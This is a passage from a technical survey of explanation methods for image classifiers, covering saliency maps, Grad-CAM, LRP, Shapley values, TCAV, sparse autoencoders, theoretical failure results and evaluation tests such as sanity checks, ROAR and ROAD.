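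Trędowicz and colleagues stress that sufficiency differs from sensitivity. A pixel may strongly affect the score even though the same information is available elsewhere in the image. The reverse problem arises with the lesion and the scanner mark. Either is sufficient for the diagnosis, so the smallest mask would keep only one, and a reader who saw only the lesion would not know that the scanner mark could produce the same diagnosis.

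### Describing the network instead of one prediction

The methods so far explain one output for one image. An engineer may also want to know what a filter or a class score responds to in general. Feature visualisation answers with a synthetic image. Simonyan and colleagues start from a blank image, keep the weights fixed and change the pixels step by step to find

the image I that maximises S(I) − λ‖I‖²

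The second term penalises extreme pixel values. The method uses the class score *S* rather than the class probability, because the probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. Using the probability gave less distinct pictures. Replacing *S* with the response of a single filter shows what that filter responds to most strongly.

The resulting pictures often combine several views of an object in one frame. Each picture produces a high score, but the search may have found only one of many images that do. *Striving for Simplicity* observes that units in the higher layers respond to such varied inputs that no single image represents what activates them. A striking picture of one pattern that activates a unit is therefore weak evidence about the other patterns that activate it.

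Network dissection compares filters with labelled photographs. Bau and colleagues, in *Network Dissection* (2017), used images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. For each filter they mark the places with the strongest responses, the top 0.5% across the whole collection, and measure the overlap with each concept:

IoU = area in both / area in either

If a filter marks 1,000 pixels, the outlines of "lamp" cover 1,500 and the two share 500, they cover 2,000 pixels in total and the overlap is 500/2,000 = 0.25. A filter counts as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeds 0.04, which is a lenient threshold. The procedure can find only concepts that somebody has outlined, and nobody has such a set of outlines for speckle patterns. It also doesn't show whether the later layers use the filter.

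Concept activation vectors start from a question that the user brings, such as whether stripes matter for "zebra". Kim and colleagues introduced the test, TCAV, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). The user collects pictures of stripes and random pictures, and a simple linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by their values in one layer of the network. The direction that separates them is the concept vector *v*. The next step is to measure whether moving the layer's values *a*(*x*) in that direction would raise the class score:

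D(x) = v · ∂S/∂a(x)

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which *D* is positive. A score of 0.8 means that moving towards "stripes" would raise the zebra score in 80 of 100 images. Since any set of pictures gives some direction, the user repeats the test with random sets and keeps only concepts whose scores differ reliably from the random ones. The score also depends on the pictures chosen to represent the concept. If all the striped pictures show fabric, the vector may represent fabric rather than stripes.

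Sparse autoencoders look for concepts without a list. They respond to a difficulty that affects dissection and feature visualisation alike, namely that one filter often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite the responses *a* at one position of a layer as a combination of many learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time:

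z = ReLU(W₁a + b₁),  â = W₂z + b₂

minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the values *zⱼ* at zero. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this kind of autoencoder to the early layers of InceptionV1, a well-known convolutional network. Researchers had previously found filters there that detect curves at various angles, with gaps between the angles. The autoencoder recovered curve detectors that filled some of those gaps and split some filters with mixed responses into more uniform parts.

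Much of the later work deals with transformers. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens and colleagues (2025) collected sparse autoencoder features, then altered them and observed the effect on the model's output. Altering the features is valuable because autoencoders are trained for accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and neither goal requires the original network to use the directions the autoencoder finds.

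### The methods side by side

Computation is given per image below unless noted otherwise in the table. "Last maps" means the grid of the last convolutional layer, typically 7 × 7 or 14 × 14.

| Method | What it needs | Resolution | Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Weights | Pixel | One backward pass | Which pixels would change the score most if they changed slightly? |
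| Gradient × input | Weights | Pixel | One backward pass | What would each pixel contribute if the score were linear? |
| Guided backpropagation | Weights and a changed ReLU rule | Pixel | One backward pass | Which pixels connect to the output through positive steps only? |
| SmoothGrad | Weights and a noise level | Pixel | About 50 backward passes | Which pixels would change the score, on average over similar images? |
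| Integrated Gradients | Weights and a baseline | Pixel | 20–300 backward passes | How does the change in score from the baseline divide among the pixels? |
| CAM | Global average pooling and one linear layer | Last maps | One forward pass | How much does each position add to the score? |
| Grad-CAM | Weights and a chosen layer | Chosen layer, usually last maps | One forward and part of a backward pass | Where do the feature maps respond that raise the score on average? |
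| Grad-CAM++ | As for Grad-CAM | As for Grad-CAM | Close to Grad-CAM | The same, with more weight for small and repeated patterns |
| Score-CAM | Feature maps and a baseline | As for Grad-CAM | One forward pass per feature map | Where do the feature maps respond whose regions give a high score on their own? |
| HiResCAM | As for Grad-CAM | As for Grad-CAM | Same as Grad-CAM | How much does each position add to the score? (exact if one linear layer follows) |
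| LRP | Weights and a rule for each layer | Pixel | One backward pass | How does the score divide if each layer splits it in proportion? |
| DeepLIFT | Weights and a baseline | Pixel | Two forward passes and one backward pass | How does the change from the baseline divide, layer by layer? |
| Occlusion | Outputs only, a patch size and a fill colour | Patch | One forward pass per position | How far does the score fall without this patch? |
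| RISE | Outputs only and random masks | Coarse grid, smoothed | Thousands of forward passes | How high is the score, on average, when this pixel is visible? |
| LIME | Outputs only and a segmentation | Segment | Hundreds to thousands of forward passes | Which segments best predict the score of altered copies? |
| Shapley values | Outputs only and a fill for absent regions | Region | Grows exponentially if exact; sampling takes many forward passes | How much does a region add, on average over all orders of appearance? |
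| Deep SHAP | Weights and a set of baselines | Pixel | One DeepLIFT pass per baseline | Approximately the same, relative to the average baseline |
| SEAMS | Weights and replacement content | Pixel | 2,000 optimisation steps | Which few pixels are enough to keep the output? |
| Feature visualisation | Weights, no input image | Whole synthetic image | Many backward passes per picture | What kind of image gives a high response? |
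| Network dissection | Photographs with outlined concepts | One filter | One forward pass per photograph in the collection | Which labelled concept does this filter overlap with? |
| TCAV | Weights, concept examples and random examples | One layer | One backward pass per image of the class, plus small classifiers | How often would more of this concept raise the score? |
| Sparse autoencoder | Responses of one layer to many images | One learned direction | Training a second network, once per layer | Which recurring patterns make up this layer's responses? |

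## What mathematical analysis proves about the maps

Mathematical analysis can settle part of what a reader may conclude from a map, which the formula for computing the map leaves open. A proof holds for every network that meets its premises, whereas an experiment covers only the networks tested. However, some of the theorems below assume random weights or infinitely many layers, so extending their conclusions to trained networks relies on measurement.

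### Maps that redraw the image

Guided backpropagation produces nearly the same crisp picture for "cat" and for "dog". Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They start with a small network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, with all weights drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. Although this network has learned nothing, they prove that with enough filters its guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class score the map starts from.

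A patch of two pixels with the values (1, 0) illustrates the mechanism. Suppose four filters have the weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two respond positively to the patch and pass the ReLU, and their average is the patch itself, (1, 0). The same happens in more dimensions with many random filters, because every filter that responds to a patch points partly towards it, and the other components cancel in the average. The fully connected layer then multiplies each filter by a random weight. The plain gradient keeps the signs of these weights, so the patch largely cancels too and noise remains. Guided backpropagation sets the negative weights to zero, so the patch no longer cancels and appears for every class.

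A network with larger filters needs more of them to copy the image accurately. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand 3 × 3 filters are enough for a colour image. A fully connected network has no small patches to average over, and even with 70,000 hidden units it gave a poorer picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters. The convolutional design therefore contributes a good deal to the clarity of these maps, which can be clear without any training.

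Trained weights violate the premise of the theorem. In VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the filters respond to some kinds of patch, such as edges, and block others. Nie and colleagues argue that the map then becomes a partial copy of the image, filtered by the convolutional layers but still the same for all classes. This step is approximate because it assumes that the units of the first fully connected layer all send back nearly the same picture. They support it with weight histograms and tests. In one test, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly until the network classified it as "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed drastically, but the guided map hardly changed.

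Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different cause of the same defect in several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. One popular version passes back only positive contributions. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units below in shares that are never negative, and with repeated division the result depends less and less on where the relevance started. Suppose every layer has two units, each of which passes 2/3 of its relevance to the unit directly below and 1/3 to that unit's neighbour. If all the relevance starts at "cat", the two units hold (1, 0), then (0.67, 0.33), then (0.56, 0.44), and after five layers (0.502, 0.498). If it starts at "dog", they end with (0.498, 0.502), so a reader couldn't tell the two maps apart.

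The theorem of Sixt and colleagues generalises this. It concerns an infinite product of non-negative matrices, one per layer. If the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal, the product converges to a matrix that turns every starting vector into the same pattern, up to a scale factor. Real networks have finitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how quickly the product converges. For 200 images, they sent pairs of random relevance vectors back through VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another standard convolutional network. Under most of the modified rules, the two vectors ended up with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

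The argument applies only when the shares are non-negative. Ordinary gradients contain negative terms, so it does not cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. It also does not cover Grad-CAM or the methods that only alter the input. The ε rule with a very small ε is excluded because it returns gradient × input in a ReLU network, and DeepLIFT is excluded because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues switched that interaction off, DeepLIFT converged like the methods the argument does cover.

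A common compromise uses a rule with negative shares in the fully connected layers and a mostly positive one in the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, the class can then change the brightness of each coarse region of the map, but not the detail inside the region. In ResNet-50, the compromise did not fix the map's insensitivity to the class, because global average pooling sends the same values to every position of the last feature maps.

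A map that hardly depends on the later layers may still mark the right place, particularly if the image contains only one object. Sixt and colleagues accept that such maps might be useful for brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where local, low-level features can be predictive by themselves. Their theorem undermines the narrower claim that the details of the map explain why the network chose one class over another.

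### Class scores with an arbitrary part

Gradient maps do depend on the later layers, but they usually explain the class score, and part of a class score can have no effect on any prediction. If the toy network's scores for "left" and "right" were 103 and 100 instead of 3 and 0, its probabilities would be exactly the same. The added amount may also differ from image to image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add an arbitrary function *g* of the image to the score of every class *c*:

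S̃_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x), and therefore ∂S̃_c/∂xᵢ = ∂S_c/∂xᵢ + ∂g/∂xᵢ

The factor e^g(x) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels. The two networks therefore give identical probabilities for every image, but the second network's gradient map can have any shape. Methods that divide the class score exactly do not prevent this, because CAM and HiResCAM would divide the *g* part as exactly as the rest, and Integrated Gradients would satisfy completeness for the sum.

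In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) built such a network by altering VGG19. They added up the values of all its final feature maps at the top-left position, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every class score. Grad-CAM then highlighted the upper left corner whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. When they computed Grad-CAM from the probabilities instead, the original and altered networks gave the same maps. Further training would not remove the fault, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the added term is zero.

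The altered VGG19 does not use the added corner term to choose a class, so the highlighted corner is not a shortcut, even though it looks like one. An engineer who collected new training data to remove the supposed shortcut would be wasting effort.

Explaining the difference between two class scores avoids this problem, because *g* cancels. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue on other grounds that users often want this comparison, since "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?" is a different question from "Why husky?" and may need a different map. The fibre sensor of Lou and colleagues already bases its heating alarm on such a difference. Explaining the probability also removes *g*, but it shrinks the gradient when the prediction is confident. With two classes, the gradient of the probability *p* equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of the score difference. The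 factor is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at *p* = 0.9999. Srinivas and Fleuret warn of the same effect in gradients of the training loss, where small disturbances can dominate the map of a very confident prediction.

None of this proves that ordinary training produces a misleading *g*. Lerma and Lucas call this conceivable but give no example. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradient maps of ordinary networks show recognisable objects at all, when the probabilities do not require it. They suggest that a class score also acts as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class (an unnormalised log-density), and that the gradient reflects this measure.

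To test the idea, they trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that pulls the implied density towards the real images. They then deleted the pixels that each gradient map ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy remained. Maps from the specially trained network identified dispensable pixels better than maps from an ordinary one, even when both sets were tested on the ordinary network. The result supports the hypothesis, but it also raises a problem for the deletion test, because a map may score well by reflecting what typical images look like rather than how the tested network works.

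The scale of the input values is partly arbitrary too, and some maps depend on it. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for handwritten digits that always give the same output, although one receives pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients are the same, but their maps differ under gradient × input and under Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. In a one-pixel version, the first network computes *x* and the second *x* + 1, so both have a gradient of 1. A white pixel has the value 1 on the first scale and 0 on the second, so gradient × input is 1 for the first network and 0 for the second. Integrated Gradients gives the same map for both networks if the baseline is a black image on each scale. For spectra or camera frames that have an average subtracted before training, it therefore makes sense to define the baseline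 as a physical state, such as "no light", and then convert it to the network's scale.

### What a complete attribution leaves open

A complete attribution accounts for the whole change in the score, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that completeness guarantees little about what happens when somebody changes the input. The theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, the attribution of an input depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the usual software form of Shapley values, satisfy both conditions.

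Two functions of a single input illustrate the problem:

f(x) = x and h(x) = 3x − 2x²

The functions *f*(*x*) = *x* and *h*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*² are both 0 at the baseline *x* = 0 and 1 at the input *x* = 1, so any complete method gives the input an attribution of 1 for both. But at *x* = 1.1, *f* has risen to 1.1 and *h* has fallen to 0.88, so a positive attribution doesn't mean that increasing the input will raise the score. An attribution of zero doesn't mean that the input has no influence, either. The function 2*x* − 2*x*² is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so its attribution is zero, but at *x* = 1 it falls at a rate of 2.

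The general proof uses the same trick. It starts with any behaviour of the network in a neighbourhood of the current image and any value for the attribution. The function stays the same in that neighbourhood but is bent somewhere between there and the baseline until the total change produces the chosen value. This requires that the input can vary around its current value, that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood, and that the family of possible networks is flexible enough to include the bent function, as it is for ReLU networks of moderate size. So for any two local behaviours, such as "rises" and "falls", there are two networks that each show one of them but have the same attribution.

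Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence in the language of statistical tests. Let a user apply any rule that guesses the behaviour from the attribution alone. The specificity is the rule's chance of being right on the worst-case network with the first behaviour, and the sensitivity is its chance on the worst-case network with the second. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which is exactly this limit, so without further assumptions the user cannot be sure of doing better than chance.

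Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues examine how often attributions mislead, starting with the curves *axⁿ* − *x*, where *a* is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. They state that a complete and linear attribution at *x* = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope in at least a quarter of cases if the average of *xⁿ* over the baseline lies between ½ and 1. This condition is too weak. With *n* = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the attribution is 0.36*a* − 0.2 and the slope is 2*a* − 1. Their signs differ only when *a* is between 0.5 and 0.56, which happens about 2% of the time. The claim holds if the baseline values also average zero. How often the attribution misleads for these curves therefore depends heavily on the baseline.

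Their experiments with real networks are more persuasive. They trained ten convolutional networks on each of three image collections and sampled 20 test images and a handful of pixels. They then moved each pixel up and down by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the direction and size of the effect hardly better than chance. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, to which the theorem does not apply, also did hardly better than chance. On tabular data with few columns, these three sometimes did much better than chance.

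Completeness alone therefore can't explain the image result. The experiment is a severe test, but it tests single pixels, which rarely matter much to a classifier, and few readers use maps that way because people read them by region. The theorem, unlike the experiment, extends to groups of pixels.

These methods can still answer several questions. If the network is linear, they all recover its behaviour exactly. For a sufficiently small change to one input, the plain gradient gives the right answer, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP may not, because they also depend on how the network behaves far away at the baseline. With a single input, a complete attribution also gives the correct change in score if that input returns to its baseline. With several inputs, it can be wrong. In the earlier example of the lesion and the scanner mark, each cue has a Shapley value of ½, but removing either one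 leaves the score unchanged.

The most dependable approach is to test the network directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether an output depends on the ten pixels of a watermark. The test would raise no false alarms and would detect a real dependence more than 90% of the time, provided that the output cannot change faster than a known rate. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Removing a suspected mark as a whole takes far fewer runs, but it tests only that one change.

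### An input that matters but carries no signal

A map can also be right about the network and still mislead a scientist about the measurement. Consider an optical detector with two channels. The first records the signal *s* plus stray light *d*, and the second, which points away from the sample, records the stray light alone:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

The best predictor of the signal is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which equals *s*. If the signal is 2 and the stray light is 5, the channels read 7 and 5. Because the predictor is linear, gradient × input gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero, namely 7 and −5. The second channel receives a large attribution although no light from the sample reaches it. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, and Haufe, Wilming and colleagues have used suppressors to criticise the usual reading of attribution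 maps.

The example holds even when cancellation is imperfect. If the signal has a variance of 1, the stray light has a variance of 4, and the second channel adds noise with a variance of 1, the best linear weights become 0.56 and −0.44. The suppressor's weight is still almost as large in magnitude as the signal channel's.

Defenders of the maps can reply that the predictor does use the second channel, since covering it so that it reads 0 raises the output from 2 to 7. A map that left the channel blank would be unfaithful and would hide from engineers that the instrument fails if that channel breaks. This reply is correct for anyone auditing the instrument, but it doesn't help a chemist who wants to know which wavelengths are characteristic of a substance and might mistake a band that records only background for one of the substance's peaks.

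For a linear model there is a separate calculation that suits the chemist. PatternNet, one of the methods that Sixt and colleagues analyse, estimates the direction in which the signal appears in the inputs:

a = Cw / (wᵀCw)

Here *w* holds the weights and *C* is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes how they vary together. In the noise-free detector, *w* is (1, −1), and the variances above give *C* the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Then *Cw* is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1, so *a* is (1, 0). The second channel's entry is zero because the stray light is uncorrelated with the signal. If both came from the same flickering lamp, the second channel would carry some information about the signal, and its entry in *a* would correctly be nonzero.

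The calculation does not carry over easily to deep networks. PatternNet applies it layer by layer, and Sixt and colleagues found that the resulting maps tend towards a single direction, whichever class the calculation starts from. They concede that this might be desirable for recovering a signal in the data, but it makes the maps useless for explaining why the network predicts one class rather than another. A more direct check is to train a second model on the suspected channel alone. If it predicts no better than chance, the channel carries no usable signal by itself, and its large attribution must come from its combination with other inputs.

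### Nearly identical images and synthetic ones

So far the image has stayed the same while the network or the question changed. An attacker can also alter the image. Srinivas and Fleuret cite Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), among others, for the finding that nearly identical images can have arbitrarily different explanations. The reason is that a function can be almost flat in value and very uneven in slope. For example, let

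f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The second term never changes the output by more than 0.01. But the slope is 11 at *x* = 0 and −9 at *x* = 0.00314, so an invisible change to the input flips the sign of the gradient map while changing the output by only 0.003.

Curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, limits how far such manipulation can go. For a one-layer model with the output *H*(*w* · *x*), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive the bound

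‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

where *M* is the signed gradient map. In the sine example the maximum curvature is 10,000, so the bound for a step of 0.00314 is about 31, and the actual change is 20. They derive a similar bound for Integrated Gradients that also involves the slope of *H* and the distance to the baseline. Both bounds assume a smooth activation function. The slope of a ReLU jumps at its corner, so its curvature has no finite maximum and the bounds say nothing about a ReLU layer.

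The bounds suggest training the network to be smoother. Bhusal and colleagues used adversarial training, which repeatedly alters the training images to cause errors in the network and trains it to classify them correctly. The maps then concentrated on fewer pixels and changed less under random noise. But they became less stable relative to changes in the network's output, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Blurring an early set of feature maps during training recovered much of the lost stability on images of clothing but very little on CIFAR-10. With either method, the steadier map describes the retrained network and is not evidence about the original.

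Someone who controls the network has more options. Sixt and colleagues mention a biased classifier, built by other researchers, that hides its bias from LIME and SHAP. Such concealment is possible because both methods run the network on artificially altered inputs, and a network can treat those differently from real ones. Feature visualisation is open to the same trick, since it relies entirely on synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues raised doubts about its reliability on these lines in 2024. A simple construction shows what can go wrong:

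u(x) = (1 − d(x)) × a(x) + d(x) × b(x)

Let *d* be 0 for photographs and 1 for the noisy or blank images from which the search starts, and let *a* respond to dogs and *b* to chessboards. The unit *u* then responds to dogs whenever the input is a photograph, but the search increases *b* and produces a chessboard. The construction assumes that someone has designed the weights, that *d* reliably separates the two kinds of image, and that the search never reaches the region of photographs. It proves that a visualisation can fail to match a unit's normal behaviour, but not that this usually happens.

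Srinivas and Fleuret give a reason for concern about networks that nobody has tampered with. The class score includes the arbitrary function *g*, so maximising it can produce different pictures from two networks with identical probabilities. They trained four versions of the same network on CIFAR-100, with accuracies from 72% to 78%, then synthesised images for each class and had an independently trained classifier label them. The classifier recognised the intended class in 59% of the images from the ordinary network, 80% of those from a version trained to have small gradients, and 16% of those from a version trained to fit the density of real images badly. The quality of the pictures therefore varied widely among networks that classified photographs about equally well. An easy precaution is to place a visualisation next to the photographs that activate the same unit most strongly. In the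 constructed example, this would put a chessboard beside photographs of dogs, making the mismatch obvious.

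## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

Trained networks often violate the premises of the proofs. Experimenters can avoid this problem by designing tests in which they know something about the right map before computing it. If they erase everything the network has learned, for example, a faithful map has to change. If they remove the pixels that a map ranks highest, the network's prediction should get worse. If they planted the cue that the network relies on, the map should mark it. Researchers have tried all of these designs, mostly on convolutional networks, and still disagree about what some of the results mean.

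### Replacing the learned weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared a trained network's saliency maps with those it produced after they replaced its weights with random numbers. They started at the output and worked back toward the input, randomizing one more block of layers at each step. This took 17 steps in Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They repeated the test on smaller convolutional and fully connected networks that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

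The gradient map and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when no learned weight remained, as expected from the proof by Nie and colleagues. Such a map is of little use to an engineer looking for a fault in what the network has learned, because it would look nearly the same if the network had learned nothing. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) ran the weight test on eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, responded to it.

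In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until each reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks had memorised their training images and could only guess on new ones. Their gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of properly trained networks. The guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly this time, but they still marked most of each digit, so a reader could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

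Integrated Gradients and gradient × input passed or failed depending on how the researchers compared the maps. Suppose a toy image has the pixel values 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, and one network has gradients of 2 and −1 at the two white pixels while another has −1 and 3. Gradient × input gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, −1 for the first network and 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 3 for the second. The signed maps have opposite signs at both white pixels, but a picture of the absolute values marks the same two pixels for each network. Similarly, in Inception v3, the rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, while the correlation between absolute values stayed high and the outline of the photographed bird remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, and got pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

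Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had partly decided the outcome. A random network may respond to a handwritten digit because nothing else is in the picture, and a trained network should respond to it too, so two similar maps could both be correct. To distinguish these responses, they designed tasks in which the correct map does not simply mark the object. In one, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in a randomly chosen half of the images and trained a network to recognise which digits had been cut. In another, they added a rectangle, a ring or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and a second to name the digit. In a third, they combined small photographs of objects from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from the first group determined the label.

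On these tasks, the guided backpropagation maps of trained and random networks differed clearly, and the trained networks' maps marked the object that mattered. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation. Their evidence is example pictures rather than counts, and they compared maps between networks but not between two classes in one network, where guided backpropagation has its best-documented defect. Their result also fits the theory of Nie and colleagues, in which trained convolutional layers filter the copied image, so networks trained for different purposes copy different parts of it.

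Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, raised a different problem. Researchers often compare maps with the structural similarity index, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1, the factor is practically equal to the covariance. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of zero and therefore look as different as the test could demand. A map that keeps half of its pattern after randomisation scores about 0.5 and seems worse, though the noise explained nothing to begin with. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, so part of their success in this test may have nothing to do with faithfulness.

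A faithful map may also stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised, because they still receive their input from trained lower layers. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layers can make the score depend on it, and the lake should be blank in the maps from before and after randomisation. Strong responses also tend to stay influential. When one channel responds five times as strongly as another and both get random weights from the same bell curve, the weaker channel contributes more in only about one draw in eight. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers in ResNet-34, which passes a copy of the signal around each group of layers, and found that the new class scores still correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should stay partly the same too.

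They then compared the two kinds of test. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks, they replaced up to 30 of the highest-ranked patches with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which had done badly in the randomisation test, did clearly better on this test than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Binder and four of the five co-authors had helped to introduce LRP, and they concede that blurring patches is also an imperfect criterion. Their main recommendation, which does not depend on this comparison, is to use randomisation as a yes-or-no check that the weights affect the map, and never to rank methods by how much their maps change.

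### Deleting what the map marks

A deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels of an image in steps and records how the network's confidence falls. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a small area is good because it means the confidence fell quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good. Petsiuk and colleagues popularised both tests in the RISE paper.

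Removing a pixel means replacing it with another value, so, as with the grey patches of occlusion, the network may fail merely because the image differs from those it was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They used ResNet-50, which classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy recovered to 63.53%, so the altered photographs still contained most of the information, but the original network could not use it in that form.

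Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and retrain the network from scratch. If the map ranked the informative pixels highest, the new network should do badly. They used 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs, produced 540 altered collections, and trained five networks on each.

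The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random order on every dataset and at every level of removal. They also did no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad did not help, but two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, far outperformed the random order. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the noisy maps, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. They could not explain why the two worked so well.

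Retraining changes what the test measures, as one of Hooker and colleagues' experiments illustrates. They generated data with 16 inputs, only four of which contained information about the label, and removed the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until all 12 uninformative inputs had been removed. They took this as proof that the test without retraining was misleading. But all 16 inputs also contained a shared disturbance, much larger than the signal. The best linear model uses the 12 inputs to estimate the disturbance and subtract it, as the optical detector with a stray-light channel did in the earlier example, so the original model did depend on those inputs. ROAR therefore measures which inputs contain information that some network could use, rather than which inputs this network used.

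Suppose every cancer image contains both a lesion and a scanner mark, but a network relies only on the lesion, and a map correctly marks it. When the lesions are removed and the network is retrained, it can learn the scanner mark and keep its accuracy, so the correct map gets a poor grade. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant cues cause this problem and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy as more of the image is removed. That would work only if the map also ranked the scanner mark fairly high.

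Later experiments found that ROAR also favours smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. With Deep SHAP, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM did much better than these, and slightly better than the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that smoothness was the reason, so they blurred their own maps, which then did about as well as Grad-CAM. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) had also found Grad-CAM among the best methods and Integrated Gradients among the weaker ones on CIFAR-10.

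Blurring might help because removing pixels according to a smooth map leaves large holes in the photograph. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can infer an isolated missing pixel from those around it, but not the contents of a large hole. Blurring a map adds no information about the network, so a test that gives blurred maps better scores partly measures something other than faithfulness.

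### What to put in the gap

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, identified another flaw in ROAR, which is that the shape of the hole can give away the label. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask of removed pixels and *x′* the altered image. Writing *I* for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, they split the outcome of the test into

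I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The test should measure only the first term on the right, the information left in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask itself. The third term can cancel the second, but it is zero if a viewer can tell from the altered image exactly which pixels are missing.

For example, a network might have to decide whether an object is on the left or the right, with both equally common. A perfect map marks the object, and the test replaces it with a flat grey patch. No trace of the object remains, so the first term is zero. The patch is on the same side as the object was, so the second term is one bit, which is all the information there is about the class. The third term is zero because the grey patch is easy to see. A retrained network can reach 100% accuracy from the position of the patch, so ROAR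 gives a perfect map the worst possible grade. This may be one reason real maps did worse than random order, since a random mask has no shape for the network to learn.

Rong and colleagues therefore try to hide which pixels were removed. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. With this fill, skipping the retraining changed the results little and reduced computation by up to 99%. The ranking of methods also depended less on whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first, two orders that had often given contradictory rankings.

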